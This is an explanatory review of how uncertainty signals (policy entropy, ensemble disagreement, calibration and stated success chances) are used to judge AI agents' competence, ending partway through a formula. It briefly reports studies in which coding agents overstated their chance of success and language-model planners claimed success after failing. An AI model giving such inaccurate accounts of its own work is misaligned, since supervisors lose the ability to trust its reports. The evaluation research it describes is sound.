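# Judging an agent's competence from its uncertainty signals, and what studies without human participants can show

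## Competence, uncertainty and the ways to evaluate an explanation

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions step by step to complete a task, such as a program that edits code until a fault is gone or a robot that drives to an address. The agent's competence is how well it achieves the task under stated conditions, including where it succeeds and where it fails. A potential user must decide whether to give each task to the agent. Many agents supply an uncertainty signal, which is a number that should help with this decision, such as a stated chance of success or a measure of how much the agent's internal models disagree.

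McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, describe a simplified version of the decision. A supervisor looks at a road network and either sends an autonomous delivery truck to its destination or declines. A bandit roams the roads and may intercept the truck. A delivery earns 1 point, a capture loses 1 point and declining loses 0.25. If p is the chance of delivery, sending the truck earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is better than declining whenever p is above 0.375. The supervisor therefore needs to know whether the chance of delivery on a given trip is above 37.5%.

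*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who faces the same choice about a coding agent. Before the work starts, a second agent estimates a 72% chance of success. The estimate is 78% halfway through and 92% once the patch is complete. Another agent, told to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

An uncertainty signal can fail the engineer in three ways, and each needs its own test. The signal may not accurately reflect the agent's internal state, that state may not predict success, or the signal may not help a person make better decisions.

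A number that a program computes directly from an agent's action probabilities necessarily reflects them, but a percentage that a language model writes down may not. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, the estimate comes from another agent built on the same model, with its own instructions and view of the task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) likewise obtains its probabilities from a separate probe, which has no influence on when the working agent stops or which tools it uses. Such a percentage may be a good or bad forecast, but it doesn't measure what drove the agent's actions. Even an accurate measure of what drove them may not predict anything, because an agent can settle firmly on a bad plan. An accurate forecast also doesn't help a supervisor who misinterprets it.

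### Where the demand for self-assessing agents came from

Much of the early demand came from robotics and defence research. In January 2019 the US defence research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) explained that autonomous systems could not tell their human partners when a change in weather or light had made them less capable. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, illustrated the aim with a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in those conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. DARPA's *CAML*, the summary page for the now-completed programme, describes the goal as systems that hold information about what they have learned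 to do, the conditions under which they learned it, and the situations in which the resulting strategies apply.

Roboticists call this ability proficiency self-assessment. In their 2021 review of possible measures, *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues distinguish three forms of it, from simplest to most sophisticated: an estimate of the probability that the robot is proficient, a set of measurements that correlate with proficiency or set bounds on it, and an explanation of the causes. Uncertainty signals mostly supply the two simpler forms. The review also describes self-assessment as part of a cycle: the robot assesses itself and communicates the result, the person forms an understanding of it, and the robot registers the person's reaction. In one example, a robot announces that it will probably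 drop a bin of screws, and its human partner hears the warning but does not understand the reason and has to ask.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Many of the agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and find out which ones bring the most reward. The rule such an agent uses to choose its actions is called its *policy*. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to every possible action in each state of the environment. At a junction, the delivery truck's policy might give 0.7 to a left turn, 0.2 to a right turn and 0.1 to going straight on. A neural network usually computes these probabilities.

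The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action, and it defines the agent's goal. The designer of the truck might set it at +1 for arrival and −1 for capture. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received after ten steps adds about 0.35. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out.

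The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a state onwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with reward, which measures only immediate performance. For example, a truck one street from its destination has received no reward yet, but its state has a high value. In practice the agent learns an estimate of this function, and the estimate can be wrong.

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. Computational studies of an agent use traces as their data. A study of competence must also define explicitly which runs count as successes, because the return is a sum of the rewards and the user may care about something else, such as whether a parcel arrived by noon.

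### Competence, performance and confidence

Norton and colleagues define a robot's proficiency at a task by four factors: the probability and extent to which the robot will accomplish the task, within a time limit, over a set of variations in the environment, and relative to the standards of the context. Average performance leaves out most of this. Suppose one truck delivers on 90% of dry days and 30% of wet ones, and another on 60% of days in any weather. If half the days are wet, both average 60%. A supervisor who knows only the average will treat them alike, although under the scoring scheme above she should hold the first truck back in the rain and always send the second. The first truck's average would also rise to 78%, with no change in the truck, if only a fifth of the days were wet. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022)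 analysed recorded traces of an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and found signs that its competence differed between scenarios, which operators would miss if they saw only aggregate statistics.

A single result is even weaker evidence. Norton and colleagues note that a poor run may reflect a lack of proficiency or circumstances outside the robot's control.

Confidence is the agent's own assessment, not a fact about its results. McGinley and Ahmed use the term machine self-confidence for an agent's perceived competence at executing a task, given uncertainty in the environment and the limits of its reasoning. Their framework splits it into five factors: whether the agent has interpreted the command correctly, whether its models fit the real world, whether its method of solving the problem is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how it has done on similar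 tasks before. When they wrote, researchers had worked out computable measures for only two factors, the quality of the solver and the outlook for outcomes. An agent could score high on either measure and still have misunderstood the command.

An agent can have little uncertainty about a task and still have little competence at it. Norton and colleagues point out that an agent can be highly confident that a sequence of actions will fail.

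### Two kinds of uncertainty

A commuter who has taken the same bus for ten years still cannot predict whether it will be three minutes late today or eight. Another year of commuting would not help, because traffic varies from day to day. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. A visitor on her first morning does not know how often the bus runs, and a week of observation would remove most of that uncertainty. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

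Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, apply the distinction to a simulated robot arm that must get a ball to a target within 30 seconds. They train several models to forecast what will happen. The spread each model predicts counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between models counts as epistemic. In the ordinary environment, total uncertainty was 0.505 bits and the forecast chance of success was 99.6%. Random noise in the arm's actions raised total uncertainty to 0.794 bits and lowered the forecast to 75.2%. States outside the range of the training data raised total uncertainty further, to 0.843 bits, of which 0.690 were epistemic, but the forecast was higher than with the noise, at 84.3%.

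The condition with the most uncertainty did not have the lowest forecast. Judging by the forecasts, a supervisor who relied only on total uncertainty would have ranked the two harder conditions in the wrong order. But the forecasts come from the same models as the uncertainty figures, and the paper does not compare the forecasts with observed success. The models also have the least data on unfamiliar states.

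More training may reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the supervisor can only accept aleatoric uncertainty or leave a margin for it. DARPA's two cars also differ in epistemic uncertainty, since the 99% figure is based on much less experience than the 90% one.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties decide how well a signal forecasts success. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among all tasks to which the agent gives 80%, it should succeed in 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts tasks into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks:

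ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |observed rate in bin k − average stated probability in bin k|

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and completes 36 of them (60%), then states 40% on another 40 tasks and completes 12 (30%). The gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22, where zero is perfect. Researchers choose the number of bins. *Agentic Self-Awareness* uses ten, and *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses twenty. Small samples distort the result because the observed rate in a bin of, say, five tasks can differ from the stated one by chance, and the formula counts that difference as error. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) describes this bias as severe in the standard estimates.

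*Discrimination* is how well the signal separates successes from failures. Its common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed directly from an uncertainty in bits, with the sign reversed. Calibration can be assessed only after that uncertainty is converted into a probability.

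Neither property implies the other. Petersen and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme models. One always returns the overall success rate, and the other returns slightly more than 0.5 for every positive case and slightly less for every negative one. The delivery game shows the losses each model would cause. Suppose 35 of 100 trips would succeed, and the supervisor believes the stated number and sends the truck whenever it exceeds 37.5%.

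| Stated chance of success | ECE | AUROC | Supervisor's action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% for every trip | 0 | 0.5 | Declines all 100 | −25 |
| 51% for successes, 49% for failures | 0.49 | 1 | Sends all 100 | −30 |
| 100% for successes, 0% for failures | 0 | 1 | Sends the right 35 | +18.75 |

The agent that always gives 35% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one trip from another. The agent that gives 51% or 49% separates the trips perfectly, though its numbers are misleading if taken literally. The second is easier to repair because a supervisor with a record of past trips could discover that the real dividing line is 50%, whereas no record would make a constant 35% informative about individual trips.

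Real agents' confidence can be both poorly calibrated and poor at separating successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues tested three language models from early 2026 on 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, succeeded in 35% of them, but agents built on it that reviewed the finished patches put the chance of success at 73% on average. Their ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated to observed probabilities, reduced this to 0.01. However, the AUROC before recalibration was only 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance, and Petersen and colleagues note that recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged as long as it keeps the order of the scores. The recalibrated signal is therefore close to a constant prediction of 35% for every task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more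 favourable case, in which agents' stated confidence was too high throughout but still useful for ranking.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It combines the two properties, so a bad score doesn't show which one is poor. On the GPT-5.2-Codex tasks, the reviewing agents' estimates scored 0.40, while a constant estimate of 35% would have scored about 0.23.

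Good discrimination does not show that a signal is useful, either. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, because discrimination does not account for how serious mistakes are. If the penalty for a captured truck were 3 points instead of 1, the supervisor's threshold would rise from 37.5% to 68.75%, and a signal that separated trips well around the old threshold might not help around the new one.

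### Three levels of evaluation

ECE and AUROC compare a signal with outcomes. Whether the signal helps a person decide better also depends on the person, and to evaluate this, researchers have borrowed a scheme from work on explaining machine learning. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms that a human understands. An uncertainty signal on a supervisor's screen meets this definition only in a limited sense, because it presents one aspect of the agent and gives no reasons.

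Their most demanding level, *application-grounded* evaluation, tests a system with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. The baseline is how much explanations from other people help with the same task. This kind of evaluation provides strong evidence but is expensive to run.

*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. The delivery game is an example. In the study that McGinley and Ahmed describe, 255 paid online workers made 30 decisions to send or hold the truck, and the experimenters compared groups with and without self-confidence reports.

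*Functionally-grounded* evaluation has no human participants. The researcher measures a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few variables a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the proxy. For example, if people have shown that they can follow short decision trees, a researcher can keep improving those trees without recruiting anyone. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

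They add that the claim should match the evaluation. For uncertainty signals, this means that the same figure can be used for two claims that need different evidence. An AUROC of 0.8 can support the claim that a signal predicts success without a study of participants, because the successes and failures are on record. If the same figure is used as evidence that the signal helps a supervisor, it is a proxy, and someone must have shown that people decide better with signals that score higher.

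Such evidence is often missing in explainable AI more broadly. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) cite a count in which only about 20% of evaluations involve people, and warn that automated measures are not guaranteed to reflect human preferences. How well people understand measures of uncertainty was one of the questions Doshi-Velez and Kim left to experiments.

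## How uncertainty signals are computed, and what each leaves out

Researchers compute uncertainty signals mainly from the probabilities an agent gives to its actions, the returns it predicts, the disagreement between several models, or the output of a language model. Each formula leaves out some information, and a failure that shows up only in that information does not change the signal.

*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) describes a toolkit that computes several such signals for reinforcement-learning agents. At each step of a trace, the toolkit returns values from −1 to 1, which the paper describes as the amount of competence along a given dimension. Four of the dimensions are Confidence, Riskiness, Stochasticity and Familiarity, but the formulas measure less than these names suggest.

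### Spread of the policy

If an agent chooses among n actions, its policy supplies n probabilities. Their entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choice. Dividing by log n, the largest possible entropy, puts the result between 0 and 1:

J = −(1 / log n) × Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Sequeira and Gervasio define Confidence as C = 1 − 2J, where J is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. Confidence is therefore 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

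Suppose a delivery truck reaches a junction with four exits. If its policy gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, J is about 0.12 and Confidence is 0.76. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, J is about 0.92 and Confidence is −0.85.

The truck with a Confidence of 0.76 may be heading for a collapsed bridge. Training raised the probability of the exit toward that bridge because it used to lead to reward. If the bridge collapsed after training and the truck's sensors can't detect it, the policy produces the same probabilities as before. The formula doesn't account for what happens after the action, so Confidence is 0.76 whether the exit is right or wrong.

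The choice of exit may not matter for the truck with a Confidence of −0.85. If all four exits reach the destination equally fast, every choice is correct and training need not favour one. A supervisor who took over at every junction with low Confidence would waste her effort at this one.

Sequeira and Gervasio report on an agent trained to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They rate its performance as very good, but its mean Confidence was −0.8. They attribute this low value to the cyclic nature of hopping, in which the differences between actions are often small. Hopper's actions are continuous torques, so they replaced J with a related measure of dispersion, and the value is not strictly comparable with the truck's.

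The training method may also have contributed. The Hopper policy was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, which maximises return plus α times the policy's entropy, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. The designer sets the weight α or a rule for adjusting it. In a one-step choice, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected return.

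Suppose an agent has four actions, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. With α = 0.2, the best action gets a probability of 0.98 and Confidence is 0.83. With α = 1, it gets 0.48 and Confidence is −0.83. The agent knows the correct values in both cases. Confidence can therefore mislead when comparing agents whose designers rewarded entropy differently. After training, designers also often have the agent always take its preferred action instead of choosing randomly, so the spread no longer affects what it does.

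Riskiness is meant to show how much depends on choosing the right action. For agents that learn a value for each action, Sequeira and Gervasio recommend the difference between the best and the worst value. This would distinguish a junction where all exits are equally good from one where a single exit leads to the bandit, provided the values are accurate. For agents that learn a policy directly, they use the gap between the two likeliest actions:

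R = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

This gives 0.92 and −0.80 for the two trucks, close to their Confidence values of 0.76 and −0.85. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which used the same formula for its StarCraft II agent, also notes that the two measures are usually similar. It suggests that Riskiness might still help identify a particularly undesirable action. With more than two actions, the printed formula can't do this reliably, because it ignores all but the two most probable actions. The probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15) both give −0.80, although only the first set includes an action with zero probability.

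### Spread of predicted returns

An ordinary value function predicts only the average return, so it gives the same value to a truck that earns 0 on every trip and one that earns +1 or −1 with equal chance. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns how likely each possible return is. For each action, Sequeira and Gervasio's agent for the video game Breakout assigns probabilities to 51 possible returns between −10 and 10. A wide distribution indicates that the same action in the same state can lead to very different returns.

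Their Stochasticity score starts from Leik's dispersion index, D, which is 0 when all the probability is on one return and 1 when half lies at each extreme. The score for an action is 1 − 4|D − 0.5|, and the toolkit averages this over all actions. If a trip can only end in delivery (+1) or capture (−1), and these are the extremes of the range, D is twice the probability of the less likely outcome. The printed formula then gives these scores:

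| Chance of delivery | Variance of return | D | Stochasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The least predictable trip gets the same score as a guaranteed delivery. The formula works as intended only while D stays below 0.5, so a low score does not by itself show that the outcome is predictable. The average over actions is also a problem because it weights actions the agent would never choose as heavily as its favourite.

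Even a sound measure of width depends on the quality of the forecast. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the variance of the learned distribution eventually comes close to aleatoric uncertainty, but that distributional reinforcement learning alone has no natural way to separate this from epistemic uncertainty. On a street the truck has rarely driven, the forecast may be wide because the agent lacks data, or narrow and wrong.

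Researchers therefore train several models and compare their forecasts. If G is the return and θ is one of the plausible models, the law of total variance gives:

Var(G) = E_θ[Var(G | θ)] + Var_θ(E[G | θ])

The average variance within the models estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between their average predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two models forecast the same trip, where delivery returns +1 and capture returns −1. If both give a 50% chance of delivery, each predicts an average return of 0 with a variance of 1, so the total variance is 1, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If one gives a 100% chance of delivery and the other gives 0%, neither prediction has any variance, but their average returns are +1 and −1. The total variance is again 1, and all of it counts as epistemic. If the models give 90% and 50%, their variances are 0.36 and 1, so the aleatoric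 part is the average, 0.68. Their average returns are 0.8 and 0, so the epistemic part is the variance between them, 0.16, and the total is 0.84.

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a split of this kind for reinforcement-learning agents and checked two limiting cases. All the variance is epistemic with no data and aleatoric with infinite data. Between these limits, the split depends on the formula. As Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe it, the method compares the models' forecasts quantile by quantile, matching low outcomes with low outcomes and high with high. Suppose one model predicts −1 or +1 with equal chance and another predicts exactly 0. The total variance is 0.5. Under the equation above, all of it is aleatoric because both models predict an average of 0. Under the quantile method, 0.25 is aleatoric and 0.25 is epistemic, because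 the models differ on both the low and the high outcome.

Acharya and colleagues computed their robot-arm figures with a version that uses entropy. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the combined forecast, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual forecasts, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part. For the models that give 90% and 50%, the total is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 are aleatoric and 0.15 epistemic.

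### The dispute over separating the two

Both splits are arithmetically correct, but researchers disagree about whether the two parts measure randomness in the world and gaps in knowledge. The answer affects what a person should do next. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) give the example of an image classifier that is unsure about an object. A human may recognise the object if it is merely unfamiliar to the classifier, but if it is hidden, asking a human does not help and someone should take another picture.

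Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raised an early objection in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, questioning both the entropy measures and the idea that the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up to a total. One difficulty, de Jong and colleagues explain, is that the total and each part have the same maximum, so if the aleatoric part reaches it, the epistemic part must be zero, even if the model has seen hardly any data.

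*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve methods that allowed the split, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the data, but the researchers estimated that this explained a correlation of at most 0.45. They concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

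de Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test. If noisy images really are the ones a model knows least about, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties must correlate. They instead changed one uncertainty at a time. They trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty, and separately scrambled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. No method kept the two fully apart. Aleatoric estimates usually rose as the training set grew, although the noise in the data was the same. The epistemic estimates did better: in an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, they followed the amount of data and were not affected by the noise.

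The two groups disagree about the test and about epistemic estimates, but both find fault with the aleatoric estimates. *HybridFlow* (2025) presents a newer method and reports correlations of only 0.149 and 0.168 between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates in regression tests. Those low correlations remove one sign of failure, but by the same reasoning they don't show that each estimate responds only to its own source of uncertainty.

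Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, identify a problem with splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts that better formulas of the same kind would not fix. Suppose a trip always takes 20 minutes, but every model in an ensemble predicts an average of 15. To fit the data, the models widen their forecasts until the standard deviation is 5 minutes. The aleatoric estimate is then above zero although the trip time has no randomness, and the epistemic estimate is zero although every model is wrong. In their experiment with an ensemble on artificial data, the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic estimate stayed low where the true curve was hard to learn and almost free of noise. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for such shared errors on held-out data.

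There is also no agreed definition of epistemic uncertainty against which to check an estimate. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) imagine a learner with two plausible models left, one in which an event is certain to happen and one in which it is certain not to. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still plausible. A third definition uses the distance from the training data, and the example doesn't contain enough information to apply it.

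Most of this evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from fixed examples with known answers. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several difficulties that reinforcement learning adds, including bootstrapping, where the agent trains its value estimates on its own later estimates, and non-stationarity, where the data change as the policy changes. The paper still finds that even biased epistemic estimates help an agent explore. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that popular entropy-based quantities can be useful for choosing which data to collect even when they are poor estimates of what they are meant to measure.

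An experiment by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues shows how roughly separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can help an agent learn. The agent had to learn the average reward of five options. All five averaged 2, but the standard deviation of their noise ranged from 0.1 to 2.1. A common training method, which replays the experiences with the largest prediction errors, kept replaying the noisy options, even though more practice could not remove their errors. The agent learned faster when it instead prioritized experiences with high epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric uncertainty. Sequeira and Gervasio's toolkit reports the same kind of prediction error as a dimension called Incongruity, so a high Incongruity value may also reflect noise.

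An estimate used to guide training only has to improve the choice of examples on average, and the agent can correct a poor choice later. But a supervisor who takes "aleatoric" to mean that more training will not help may give up on an agent that could have improved.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble can also supply a signal without any attempt to measure randomness. For Familiarity, Sequeira and Gervasio use K models that each predict the next state of the environment from the current state and action. Each model trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. Where experience is plentiful, the models should agree, and where it is scarce, they should differ. If d(i, j) is the distance between the predictions of models i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

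F = 1 − (2 / K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. With three models and a distance of 0.1 between every pair, it contains six terms of 0.1, so F = 1 − (2/9) × 0.6 ≈ 0.87. Counting each pair once would give 0.93. The result also depends on the number of models. Ten models with the same distance of 0.1 between every pair give 0.82, so scores from ensembles of different sizes are not directly comparable.

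If all three models make the same error, every distance is 0 and F is 1. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give the extreme case of an ensemble whose members start out identical and so never disagree, however wrong they are. They warn that members with the same architecture and learning rule may also converge on the same predictions. The three models also draw their samples from one pool of experience, so if the truck has never driven on ice, no sample contains ice, and all three may predict that the brakes will work as usual.

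Training an ensemble's members on different samples of the data helps only in part. Jiménez and colleagues compared ensembles with a reference built by training models on many independent datasets. Ensembles whose members all trained on the same data captured only the variation from random starting points and data order. Ensembles trained on resampled data still underestimated the full variation.

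The choice of distance measure can also hide disagreement. For models that predict a single next state, Sequeira and Gervasio use cosine distance, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. If one model predicts that a robot will be 1 metre ahead and moving at 1 metre per second, and another predicts 2 metres and 2 metres per second, the cosine distance between the predictions is 0.

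Accurate and unanimous predictions don't show that the agent acts well, because the models predict what follows from an action, while the policy chooses the action. If a truck has met the bandit a hundred times on the same road, its models may predict the capture perfectly even though its policy still takes that road, and Familiarity would be close to 1. High Familiarity therefore suggests that the agent has relevant experience, but that experience may consist mostly of failures.

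### Signals from language-model agents

Anyone who can send a language-model agent a message can ask for its chance of success. The prompt describes the task and may include a record of the work so far, and the agent replies with a percentage. There is no formula to inspect, so the timing and wording of the question are part of the method. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) collects estimates before the model attempts short Python tasks. In longer software-repair tasks, it collects a new estimate after each tool call, such as running a test. Most earlier research measured models' confidence in answers they had already given, which is too late for a supervisor deciding whether to assign the task.

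The sure-but-wrong case also occurs here. Kaddour and colleagues found that some agents with a 22% success rate predicted 77%. In the delivery game, where the expected score per trip is 2p − 1, the predicted rate would give +0.54 and the real one −0.56. An agent may also not recognise its failure after finishing a task. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that plan a simulated robot's actions and end the task themselves by calling a tool. It compared each model's judgement of whether it had succeeded with the actual state of the simulated world, and found that the models sometimes reported success after a failure.

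A language model can also state its uncertainty about facts. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent for text adventure games into two models. One writes short claims about the game world and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions using the claims and labels instead of the full history, so the labels are an input to the agent's decisions, unlike a percentage from a separate probe. Over an episode, the labels' Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28, and the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%.

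These labels do not give the agent's chance of success. An agent can be certain of facts that prevent it from succeeding, such as that a door is locked and that it has no key. It can also be fairly sure of every fact and still have a substantial chance of failing. If a plan needs five independent facts to be true and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The spread of the labels also partly reflects a design choice, because Singh and colleagues reward the model during training for using the full range, much as Soft Actor-Critic rewards entropy.

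Token probabilities provide an uncertainty signal that doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole text. If every token in a 200-token patch has a probability of 0.99, the patch has a probability of about 13%. A 400-token patch with the same token probabilities has less than 2%, even though the model is no less certain about each token. Averaging over tokens removes this effect of length, but both measures still mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about substance. For example, a model may split its probability between two variable names when either would work equally well.

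Repeated sampling instead compares the content of the agent's results. The researcher runs the agent several times on the same task and measures how often the results agree. If eight of ten runs give the same answer, the signal is 0.8. For code, the researcher needs a way to test whether two differently written patches do the same thing. The task must also be safe to repeat, which excludes tasks such as sending a payment. The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most likely token. At a temperature of zero, the runs will be almost identical and agreement will be close to 1, regardless of the model's competence. At any temperature, the runs can repeat the same mistake because they all come from the same model.

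The division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also harder to apply to these agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix "the login fault" and the program has two. More training would not reveal which one the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but asking the user would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that deciding which uncertainties count as reducible becomes subjective in such exchanges. They recommend that agents ask for missing information and explain in words what they are unsure about.

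| Signal | Source of uncertainty captured | Access needed | Failure it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (policy entropy) | Even spread of choice over actions, whatever the reason | Action probabilities | A firm preference for a wrong action |
| Riskiness (policy version) | Closeness of the two likeliest actions | Action probabilities | A wrong favourite, or danger in a less likely action |
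| Spread of predicted returns (Stochasticity) | Mainly aleatoric, after enough training | A value function that predicts a distribution | A narrow forecast in the wrong place |
| Ensemble disagreement (Familiarity) | Part of epistemic uncertainty | Several trained models of the environment | An error that all models share, or a bad policy in a familiar situation |
| Stated chance of success | No fixed source; varies with prompt and timing | The ability to question the model | A mistake the model does not recognise |
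| Token probabilities | Choice of wording and of content together | Probabilities for each token | A wrong answer in predictable words |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Variation between samples from one model | Several runs of the same task | The same mistake in every run |

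## A competence study without participants, step by step

SRI International, a research institute in California, used several of these signals in two linked studies funded by DARPA. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Pedro Sequeira, Jesse Hostetler and Melinda Gervasio, analyses an agent that plays a combat task in StarCraft II. In 2023, Sequeira and Gervasio added agents for Hopper and Breakout and released the software as the IxDRL toolkit. Neither study had human participants. The researchers ran the agents, computed measures from the traces and interpreted the results themselves.

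In both studies, the researchers train an agent, record 1,000 traces and compute several measures at every step of every trace. They then group traces with similar measures, look for features of the task that go with high or low values, and watch replays to interpret what they find. They call the measures "interestingness" dimensions because an unusual value might make a person want to investigate.

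### The StarCraft agent and its record

The agent commands the Blue force, which starts at the bottom of the map with infantry, either Marines or Marauders. Its main objective is to destroy a command centre at the top. Three lanes lead there, and obstacles may block any of them. In the two side lanes, Red forces guard other buildings. Blue usually gains SiegeTanks if it defeats the guards of a Factory, and Banshees, which are attack aircraft, if it defeats those of a Starport. Banshees can fly over obstacles, and the Red units that defend the command centre cannot attack aircraft. The starting units, obstacles and enemies vary at random between scenarios.

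The agent destroyed the command centre in 36% of the 1,000 traces, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. Sequeira and Gervasio set up the training so that their agents would fall short of optimal play, which gave them failures to analyse as well as successes.

These percentages are already evidence about competence, and calculating them required no uncertainty signal. If the 1,000 scenarios were independent random draws, the 95% margin of error on the 36% is about 3 percentage points. But a supervisor also needs to know which scenarios the agent can handle, and the researchers expected their measures to help with that.

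### Value, Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity

The toolkit has seven dimensions. The previous section gives the formulas for Confidence, Riskiness, Stochasticity and Familiarity. The other three are based on the agent's value function V(s), its estimate of the expected return from state s, and do not measure uncertainty.

*Value* rescales this estimate to run from −1 to 1:

Value = 2 × (V(s) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min) − 1

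V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest estimates across all steps of all traces, so Value compares a state only with other states in the same agent's traces. If a delivery truck's estimates run from −1 to −0.4 and average −0.5, its mean Value is 0.67, even though every estimate is a net loss of points. Sequeira and Gervasio link the Hopper agent's mean Value of more than 0.5 to its strong performance, but a poor agent could get the same figure. They also want the measures to work while the agent is performing the task, when V_min and V_max would have to come from earlier traces.

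*Goal Conduciveness* measures how fast the estimate is rising or falling. If v′ is its change per step, after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, then:

G = sin(arctan(100 × v′))

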